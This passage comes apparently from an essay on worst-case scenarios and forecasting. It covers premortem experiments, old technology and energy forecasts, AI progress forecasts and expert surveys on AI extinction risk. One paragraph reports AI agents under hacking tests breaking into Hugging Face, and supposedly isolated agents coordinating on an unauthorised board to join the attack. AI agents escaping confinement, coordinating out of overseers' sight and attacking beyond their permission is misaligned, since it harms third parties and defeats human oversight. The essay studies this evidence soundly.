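Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 swine flu outbreak. According to Collins, the five conditions included listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and holding a premortem. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. Confidence rose again after the students suggested solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group.

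Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop. They gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach by requiring everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed completely. Others imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after the premortem, with an effect size of about 0.8 standard deviations. That is conventionally a large effect, but with only about 18 students per group, the true effect could be much smaller. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups.

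Lower confidence isn't necessarily better calibrated. Judging calibration requires knowing how often plans like these succeed, and these experiments measured only how people felt about a single plan. If the password plan was almost certain to work, the students who held a premortem became less accurate.

The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), consisted of three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set themselves goals for their health or for solving anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it, while others imagined a good result, imagined an unspecified one or did nothing. The premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it also blamed the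 imagined failure more on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as looking up more information or changing their prediction.

Most participants had no control over a basketball score, so luck was often a reasonable answer there, but it was less reasonable for health goals. The phone company's premortem would have been much less useful if everybody had written that the customers were in a bad mood.

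The number of reasons someone has to list may also matter. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed that people judge an outcome partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind. A student who lists three ways to fail an exam finds it easy and concludes that she might well fail. If she has to list 12, she struggles after the first few and concludes that failure is unlikely. A facilitator who asks for every possible cause of failure could therefore make a team more confident.

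Sanna and Schwarz reported that students overcame overconfidence and the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do poorly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and failed. They advised caution about the original conclusions until more researchers have tried to replicate them.

There is less evidence on ranges. Newby-Clark and colleagues note that some researchers, though by no means all, have found that people give wider ranges after writing alternative scenarios. They add that the range can widen without the central forecast changing.

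Forecasters who assign probabilities instead of writing scenarios don't necessarily do better. Hu and Simmons (2023) found that asking people for a full distribution, meaning a probability for each possible outcome, usually increased their overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The researchers had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research had suggested. A manager who divides 100% among the fifth, sixth, seventh and eighth months may become surer that the launch will happen in the sixth.

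### Exercises that did lengthen estimates

Some exercises do make people predict later dates. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) had people plan from the last step back to the present. In the first of four experiments, 232 students imagined that it was two in the afternoon and they had a dinner date at eight. They filled in a timeline of everything they would do to get ready. Some began at eight and worked backwards, some began at two, and some had no instructions about the order. The students who worked backwards expected to be ready later.

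Wiese and colleagues found the same effect in all four experiments. In the fourth, they also asked participants when they had actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Participants' answers to follow-up questions suggest that planning backwards drew their attention to interruptions, obstacles and steps they would otherwise have missed.

The phone company could plan its launch this way, working backward from the last day. On that day somebody switches the assistant on. This requires a lawyer's approval, which requires final test results, which require staff who know how to run the tests. The team may realise at this point that it hasn't hired them. This method may have worked when worst cases did not because people didn't have to imagine a fiasco, and so had no reason to explain one away.

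Splitting a task into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, has had mixed results. Wiese and colleagues report that Kruger and Evans reduced the bias this way in 2004, but that similar methods did not reduce it in two 1997 studies. Unpacking seems to help less when a task has few parts, has easy parts, or lies in the distant future. A detailed plan can even make people more optimistic, perhaps because each step looks manageable on its own.

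Asking people directly about obstacles is no more dependable. Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010) found that it lengthened predicted completion times, but Byram (1997) and Hinds (1999) did not. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people want to finish soon, so they find reasons to dismiss obstacles that others raise. Imagining the task from an outside observer's perspective may help, which fits the behaviour of the tax readers.

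Reference class forecasting has somewhat firmer support. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) first asked 322 people whether they usually finished projects late. On average, they said they finished slightly later than predicted, but knowing this did not make their next predictions less optimistic. In four further studies with 1,425 people in total, some participants followed a structured procedure for recalling relevant past projects and basing a prediction on them. Compared with control groups, the procedure reduced optimistic bias in three of the four studies. Like Fox in the textbook story, the participants seem to have needed a procedure that made them use what they already knew.

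### From deadlines to decades

Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tasks without a deadline, to groups, or to organisations that use formal scenario methods, such as the oil company Shell. Forecasts about AI differ from student essays in all these ways and others.

The experiments are most relevant to AI developers who predict their own progress. Like the students, these developers care about the result and believe they can influence it. If they react the same way, a developer could write a detailed account of how the next system might be delayed and still announce the date she had in mind before writing it.

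Ministers, journalists and most other people who read AI scenarios are more like the readers of the tax stories. They have less control over what happens and may know little else about the subject, so a scenario could change their expectations considerably. The tax experiment gives no reason to think that their expectations would become more accurate.

In the student experiments, the pessimistic story was always the slow one, so a reader who believed it expected a later date. The most alarming AI scenarios are fast ones, so believing them could instead add to optimism about speed. The experiments don't show whether such scenarios correct optimism about consequences, because none of them asked people to forecast how much harm a technology would do.

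Sales forecasts are closer to technology forecasts in that the forecaster doesn't control what customers buy. But a sales forecaster usually has years of past figures and learns within months whether she was right. There are no past cases of human-level AI, and nobody will know the answers to some questions for decades.

Researchers could still test part of the claim. They could randomly assign forecasters to receive a worst-case AI scenario, an uneventful one or none, then ask all of them for probabilities of events over the next year, such as whether a regulator will report a particular kind of accident. A year later, they could score the forecasts to see which group was most accurate about the near future.

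## Have technology forecasts been too optimistic?

Past technology forecasts have been too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others, depending on the technology and on whether the forecast was about speed or consequences. Students underestimate how long their essays will take, but that doesn't mean experts expect too much of new technologies. A worst-case scenario can correct optimism only where people are optimistic to begin with.

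### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, the strategist who described nuclear war in detail, later turned to civilian technology. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade Kahn and Wiener's list of predictions. Each expert rated every prediction from 1 to 5, as Muehlhauser explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). A 1 meant that the prediction was remarkable and had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the predictions met this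 standard.

The best-rated predictions included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies with a sustained trend, where falling costs let more people contribute and keep the trend going.

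Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a score much higher than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations separately, calling them even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. On that reading, each of the 100 innovations on the main list should have had a better than 83% chance, and more than 83 of them should have arrived on time.

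The grading may explain some of the shortfall, but more generous marks on a few predictions would not close the gap between 45 and 83. The judges disagreed most about vague predictions, such as new techniques for keeping fit. We also have no poll from 1967 showing how likely other experts thought the same innovations were.

Albright's method can detect when a technology came later than predicted but not when it came earlier, because a prediction that something will exist by 2000 is still correct if it appears sooner. The list also leaves out technologies that nobody expected. The economist John Kay thinks that someone projecting from the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicine and daily life, and too little in electronics.

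The grades also don't measure optimism about consequences, because the judges assessed only whether an innovation had arrived, not how it affected people. Kahn's years of imagining disasters evidently didn't make him cautious about how soon innovations would arrive, although one man's example is weak evidence.

### Energy use and energy costs

Forecasts of American energy use were wrong by more than their writers thought possible. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared old forecasts for the year 2000 with the country's actual primary energy use that year, which was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

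| Forecast | When made | Exajoules predicted for 2000 | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Last official forecast before the oil embargo | Before late 1973 | 201 | 95% |
| Revised version of the official forecast | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

For decades, energy use had grown in step with the economy, and most forecasters assumed this would continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Americans found ways to use energy more efficiently. Hudson and Jorgenson were about right on the prices of oil and electricity in 2000 but still overestimated energy use by 63%. According to Craig and colleagues, models of this type produce the correct figure only if given prices several times higher than the real ones.

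These forecasters were too pessimistic about how quickly efficiency would improve. But the Atomic Energy Commission had used rapidly growing demand to argue for nuclear power, and its 1962 forecast also assumed that reactors would become cheap. They didn't, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped. A forecast that overestimated energy use could therefore be too pessimistic about efficiency and too optimistic about nuclear power.

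Amory Lovins, who campaigned for a "soft path" of low energy use, came very close to the true total but was much less accurate about where the energy would come from. His scenario for 2000 had no nuclear power and a much larger share of renewable energy than the country's actual 7%.

More recent forecasts of energy costs have also tended to be too pessimistic about how fast costs would fall. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of the 2019 costs of six technologies, including solar panels and wind turbines. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models that extended past trends. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that the median forecasts were higher than the real cost for five of the six technologies. The models did better than the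 experts, whose ranges contained the true cost less often.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts forecasting the cost and performance of technologies are often seriously overconfident, giving ranges so narrow that the real value falls outside them too often. A pessimistic scenario might persuade such experts to extend the bad end of the range, but the cost forecasts needed to extend further at the good end.

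### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

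| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were linked, because better language models raised all the scores together. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen if they were independent, but 2.3% if they were as closely linked as possible. A 2.3% chance is still low, but with links that close, the four outcomes would count as one surprise rather than four.

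Moving these forecasts later to correct for the planning fallacy would have made them worse, because they were already too pessimistic about the technology's speed. The same correction would have improved the tournament's forecasts about climate technology, which were too optimistic. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture between 32 and 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured.

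Experts made a similar error about AI in a later survey. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of programming-contest problems. At the time, the best model solved none of the hard ones without external tools. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

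A commenter on these results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that can solve 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but a possible one. The survey also asked about the best score by any model, so a lucky run by any one of them could raise the result.

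Some forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky once forecast human-level AI by 2025, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, by its writers' own grading. People who write about AI's dangers may be more prone to this error than the experts in the surveys, but a few examples can't establish that.

Experts have also moved their long-range forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date by which they expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so a jump this large suggests that either the old dates were too late or the new ones are an overreaction, though nobody yet knows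 which.

Test scores also show only when AI first has an ability, so someone could underestimate the scores and still expect AI to change hospitals or factories sooner than it does. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores, and that some models have seen the questions during training.

### Warnings old enough to judge

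Warnings about consequences are harder to assess, but some are old enough to compare with events. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England would decline whether it burned its coal quickly or slowly. He did not foresee oil. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) modelled the world economy with fixed stocks of resources and predicted collapse. As Craig and colleagues recount, critics found that the modelled economy no longer tended to collapse once they allowed for innovation and substitution. In both cases, pessimism about the speed of innovation led to pessimism about consequences.

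Other pessimists did better, including a group at the oil company Shell led by Pierre Wack. In the 1960s the group wrote scenarios that ranged from trouble-free growth to political limits on production, and it identified the growing power of a few oil-producing countries as the main danger. Craig and colleagues credit the exercise with helping Shell respond more readily to the 1973 embargo, although the group never claimed that an embargo was likely.

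Internet experts gave a well-known warning in autumn 2004. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) reports a survey of 1,286 people, most of them invited experts and their contacts. Of those surveyed, 66% agreed with a statement that information networks or the national power grid would suffer at least one "devastating attack" within ten years, 11% disagreed and 7% challenged the statement. The other 16% didn't respond, according to Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, so 79% of those who answered agreed.

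By the end of 2014, hackers had stolen the details of tens of millions of customers from American shops and banks. But no attack had blacked out a large part of the United States or shut down its internet, so on most readings the prediction of a "devastating" attack was wrong. We can't be sure, because the survey never defined "devastating". One respondent thought such attacks already happened every 6 to 12 months, and asked whether the word meant an attack that killed people.

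We also can't tell from the answers how confident people were. They could have agreed whether they thought an attack had a 55% chance or was certain. If everyone who agreed had put the chance at 60%, a decade without one would have been only mildly surprising.

The same people answered other questions about the decade to 2014.

| Prediction | Share who agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack on networks or the power grid | 66% | No, on most readings |
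| More surveillance by governments and businesses | 59% | Yes |
| People use the internet to filter out views they disagree with | 32% | To some extent, but researchers dispute how much |
| Secure and widespread online voting | 32% | No |

Most of the experts feared an attack that didn't come, and most were right about surveillance. Half rejected or disputed the warning that people would filter out opposing views, a judgment that now looks too optimistic. Asking this group to be more pessimistic generally would have improved some of its answers and worsened others.

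A later survey by the same organisations defined its terms better. According to Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers*, it asked whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself and its people. Widespread harm meant significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Lever (2014), in *'Major' hacking attack in US looms*, reports that 61% of about 1,600 experts said yes.

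The closest case is probably NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world. That is less than tens of billions, and many countries shared the loss, so the threshold was probably not met. A defender of the warning can reply that NotPetya came within a factor of two or three of it, a comparison no one could make if the warning had used only a word like "devastating".

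### Warnings about AI that have met evidence

Some AI warnings have come true in a limited form. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought that their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

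Worst-case stories about AI often include agents that escape confinement and coordinate without permission. The incident is strong evidence that this can happen, so readers who dismissed these stories because this step seemed absurd should now take them more seriously. It is much weaker evidence for later steps, such as AI gaining lasting control of critical systems, which need separate evidence.

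Evidence on another warning has been more reassuring. Many people fear that AI could help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), novices attempted laboratory work in biology. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly help them on the trial's primary measure.

This counts against the claim that those models made novices much more capable. But a result that isn't statistically significant may not rule out a modest benefit, and AI models have improved since mid-2025. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who might be the more dangerous user.

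The evidence on how AI affects jobs is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with a year's experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters it surveyed blamed AI, while others blamed the wider economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

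Mass unemployment, a worst-case scenario, has therefore not happened so far. A milder warning, that AI would make it harder for young people to get their first job, may be right, but the fall in hiring does not prove it. Researchers would need to know how many young people these companies would have hired without AI.

### How to score worst cases

We learn very little about a writer from a single worst case that doesn't happen. Suppose a reader thinks a writer's scenarios are equally likely to have a 5% chance each of happening or a 1% chance each. If one scenario doesn't happen, the reader should lower the probability of the 5% view only from 50% to 49%, because the scenario was unlikely to happen either way.

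A disaster is more informative. If the reader picks one scenario in advance and it comes true, the probability of the 5% view should rise to 83%. But people usually pick out the writer who described a disaster after it has happened. A writer with 40 independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance, has an 87% chance that at least one will come true, and so does a writer with 200 independent, far-fetched scenarios, each with a 1% chance. A reader who hears only about the success can't tell the serious writer from the one with far-fetched scenarios.

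A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. Craig and colleagues point out that the 1963 projection by Resources for the Future was about right for energy use in 1980 because two errors cancelled out. Energy use grew faster than projected before the oil embargo and more slowly afterwards. By 2000 the projection was 37% too high.

A fair test would start with a complete list of scenarios, fixed before anyone knows what happened. If 40 independent scenarios produce no disasters, a reader who gave the 5% view a 50% probability should lower it to 16%, a much larger change than one scenario can justify. But if all 40 depend on the same event, such as one company losing control of its AI, they may all happen together or not at all, so they provide about as much evidence as one scenario.

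Each scenario would also need a deadline, a probability and a definition of how much harm counts. The probability should depend on whether people act on the warning. A scorer should also compare the results with a simple rule, although a rule that never predicts a disaster will usually look accurate until one occurs. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

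Some worst cases are amounts, and these are easier to score. Suppose an official estimates that patients in a flu wave will need 1,000 hospital beds in the worst case, meaning there is a 5% chance they will need more. Out of 100 independent estimates like this, about five should be too low. If none are, the official's worst cases are probably too extreme, since the chance of that happening with accurate 5% estimates is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The thesis students' worst cases were not extreme enough, since just over half of the students missed their worst-case dates.

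A scoring rule can measure the size of these errors too:

- score = 0.95 × (outcome − worst case), if the outcome is higher
- score = 0.05 × (worst case − outcome), if the outcome is lower

A lower score is better. If the flu wave needs 400 beds, 600 fewer than the official forecast, she scores 0.05 × 600, or 30. If it needs 1,400, 400 more than she forecast, she scores 0.95 × 400, or 380. Each bed she underestimates by adds 19 times as much to her score as each bed she overestimates by, so she has good reason to be cautious. But overestimating still adds to her score, and she can expect her best score if she gives the number she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

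Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions may not be a good guide to whose long-term warnings to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Only 38 questions had resolved, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

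A fair record must also include disasters that nobody forecast. Many people blamed California's power cuts of 2000 and 2001 on the state energy commission's failure to foresee the growth in demand. But Craig and colleagues report that its forecasts of peak demand were generally within 5% of actual demand, and usually too high. The cuts came from a dry winter, growing demand in neighbouring states, many power plants shutting down at once and a badly designed market. A review of the demand forecasts alone would rate the commission highly, even though almost nobody had expected these events to happen together.

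## How surveys of experts ask about the worst outcomes of AI

Most numbers people quote about how experts see the dangers of AI come from surveys. Whether a survey collects worst-case scenarios or forecasts depends largely on the wording of its questions.

An expert might expect AI to improve hospital care and also think there is a 5% chance that by 2035 a faulty AI system used in most hospitals will harm thousands of patients before anyone notices.

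| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What is the most harmful change you can foresee? | The faulty system |
| How probable is that by 2035? | 5% |
| Is a story about such a system plausible? | Yes |
| What worries you most? | Privacy, because hospitals already leak records |
| Will most patients be better off? | Yes |

All five answers are honest and consistent with each other. But a journalist who saw only the first could report that an expert predicts mass harm in hospitals, and one who saw only the last could call her an optimist.

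### Essays about the future

Elon University has canvassed experts about digital technology since 2005, often with Pew Research Center. In a canvassing, researchers invite people they consider knowledgeable instead of drawing a random sample, so the percentages describe only those who answered.

A 2018 survey asked 979 experts whether advances in AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than they were at the time. Of these, 63% said yes and 37% said no, and people in both groups wrote about serious worries.

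Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* describes a 2023 survey in which researchers asked experts about benefits and harms separately. For harms, they asked about the "most harmful or menacing changes in digital life that are likely to occur" by 2035. Of the 305 experts, 37% were more concerned than excited about current trends, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

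The 2018 question was about how most people would fare, and the 2023 question was about the experts' own feelings. An expert can expect most people to be better off and still feel more concerned than excited. The two groups also contained different people. Comparing the answers therefore doesn't show whether experts became much gloomier in those five years.

The question about harms combines a worst case ("most harmful") with a forecast ("likely"). Suppose an expert thinks more online fraud is likely and gives a massacre by autonomous drones a 5% chance. She will write about fraud if she follows the wording exactly, but about drones if she pays more attention to "most harmful or menacing". Her readers won't know which way she read the question.

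The answers vary accordingly, and Pew Research Center published three different kinds under the same heading. Ravi Iyer, a technology researcher, gave a forecast that a rogue state "will build autonomous killing machines" with disastrous unintended consequences. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher, gave something closer to a worst-case scenario. He wrote about what "could" happen, and said that protest and the open exchange of ideas could disappear "in the worst case". Frank Bajak, a journalist, gave a conditional forecast that governments in much of the world will abuse the technology unless the trend towards autocracy reverses. Pedro Lima, a roboticist, answered the same question mostly with benefits, such as robots taking over dangerous and dirty work.

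In 2025, a more neutral question drew a wider mix of answers from 301 experts, who wrote nearly 200 full responses about how AI might change what it means to be human. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center now runs the canvassings. In its *Essays Part I*, the consultant Rabia Yasmeen imagines that AI will save everyone six hours of digital chores a day by 2035, and that people will use the time to explore the world and see their families. Eric Saund, a research scientist, expects human competence to wither as people come to depend on AI.

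The experts were not asked why they had chosen a bright or a dark version, so readers learn the reason only when a writer volunteers it. Paul Saffo, who does explain his approach, thinks precise prediction is futile because the most important causes have yet to occur, so he offers "speculative probes" instead. Some are dark, such as an angry teenager who might bring down civilization with an AI science project, and others are comic, such as an AI that wins an Academy Award and a spellchecker that still doesn't work. His stated reasons for making parts of the list misleading are brevity and provoking thought, rather than correcting optimism or preparing for a disaster. He doesn't say which parts are misleading, so readers can't tell how many of these events he expects.

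Other writers give partial clues about why experts write worst cases. Schiff introduces one passage with "pessimistically speaking". Gary Grossman, who works on AI at the public relations firm Edelman, suggests that the downside seems dramatic because people can already feel future dangers in what is happening today. His suggestion explains why harms come to mind so easily more than it explains why someone would write a worst case.

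In the latest canvassing, between December 2025 and February 2026, the researchers first asked experts multiple-choice questions. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. The experts divided almost evenly on whether most people would be satisfied with AI's influence over their lives, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the reverse and 33% equal amounts of both.

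The essay prompt that followed was less balanced. Respondents who expected AI's role to grow were invited to discuss how people might "embrace, resist and/or struggle" with the change, what new vulnerabilities might arise and how to make people more resilient. An essay full of vulnerabilities therefore answers the prompt directly, and readers can infer little from it about how likely its author thinks those vulnerabilities are.

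A few of the essay titles are much more definite. Mikhail Samin, who co-founded an AI safety institute, expects AI's likely impact to be "that people stop existing". David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks reducing the risk of extinction should be an overriding priority. Someone could think extinction quite unlikely and still agree with Krueger, because the loss would be so large.

Essays like these can show what harms experts have thought of and how they think each might come about. The scenario-writing study by Kieslich and colleagues had a similar purpose, and it openly asked participants for negative impacts. But counting the essays that mention a harm doesn't measure how many experts expect it, or even how many believe it is possible, since a writer with only a page leaves most things out.

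### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading conferences to estimate probabilities. Its best-known question, quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), is how likely AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Disempowerment here would mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

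The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
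| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Median year for machines to outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median year for automation of every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, possibly in part because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 researchers say 5% and 50 say 10%, so the median is 5%. If one of them switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by a twentieth of a percentage point. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a slightly smaller share would have put the median below 10%. Some of the change may also reflect who took part, since different people answered in the two years.

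Neither average shows how much researchers disagree. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces the results of a December 2024 survey with the same median. A quarter of its respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. The same pattern explains how most respondents can be hopeful when the median chance of catastrophe is 5%. In this invented example, five researchers each divide a probability of 100% among four outcomes.

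| Researcher | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The last column has a median of 5% and a mean of 15.2%, close to the real figures for 2023. Without researcher E, the mean would be 4%. Four of the five researchers think a good outcome is more likely than both kinds of bad outcome combined.

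In a 2023 survey of AI experts, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

### What the wording changes

AI Impacts randomly gives respondents different versions of the question about extinction, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the wording. According to its *FAQ*, the median answers to the three versions in 2023 were 5% for the general one, 5% for one that added a deadline of 100 years, and 10% for one that asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

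The specific version should have had the lower median. If people lose control of AI and die out, then AI has caused their extinction, so the general version covers every case that the specific one does, as well as others, such as a war fought with weapons that AI designed. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same kind of mistake about the invasion of Poland. Naming a mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Respondents' preference for round numbers may exaggerate the gap, since the medians could move from 5% to 10% without many people changing their answers.

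AI Impacts argues that the versions of the question still support one conclusion. If the typical researcher gives a 5% chance within 100 years, the chance without a deadline must be at least that high. A median of 5% therefore looks like a fairly robust description of what respondents say, but the agreement between versions doesn't make the figure accurate, and there is no record of human extinctions to check it against.

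Wording matters even more for dates. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median for automating every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why it is so large. People can therefore cite the same survey to support either a frightening story about rapid progress or a reassuring one.

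### Rating scenarios that somebody else wrote

Researchers can also describe possible futures themselves and ask experts to rate them. This makes the answers easier to compare, because every expert rates the same descriptions.

In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance about several scenarios in which AI causes an existential catastrophe, and published the results in 2021. They asked the researchers to assume that such a catastrophe had already happened and to estimate how likely each scenario was to explain it. The researchers disagreed widely, and most were very unsure of their answers.

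The assumption is useful for deciding which dangers to study, but it makes the percentages easy to misread. Suppose a researcher thinks that if there is a catastrophe, there is a 40% chance that an AI takeover will be the cause. If she also thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe, she puts the overall chance of one caused by an AI takeover at 2%. A reader who misses the "if" will think her estimate is 40%, which is 20 times too high.

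The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same experts for forecasts repeatedly. One question described slower and faster scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute couldn't easily define an event that would show which scenario had occurred, so it asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average prediction for the "rapid" scenario was 23%.

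The institute's report first presented this number as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, recounts that the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected. The two quantities can differ considerably. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened. She also expects that if progress is slower, 17% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway, because the descriptions are open to interpretation. Her prediction is then

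0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17% = 23%,

more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

In spring 2026, the panel also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. People could agree on whether that had happened much more easily than on whether humanity had been disempowered, although they might still argue about whether AI was the cause.

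*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds so that they can reconsider their views. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, both assuming business as usual and assuming that people take practical measures to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, they gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With the measures, only five risks were above 10%, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how much the experts think precautions would help, which a single worst-case scenario can't show.

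The percentages themselves are harder to accept. All 24 risks had a chance above 5%. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance and the other six have 5%, the probability that at least one will happen is

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 = 89%.

The risks probably overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings. The experts may also have judged the risks one at a time and given probabilities that were too high in total, as Redelmeier's physicians did with outcomes. It is less likely that the experts think a catastrophe within five years is almost certain.

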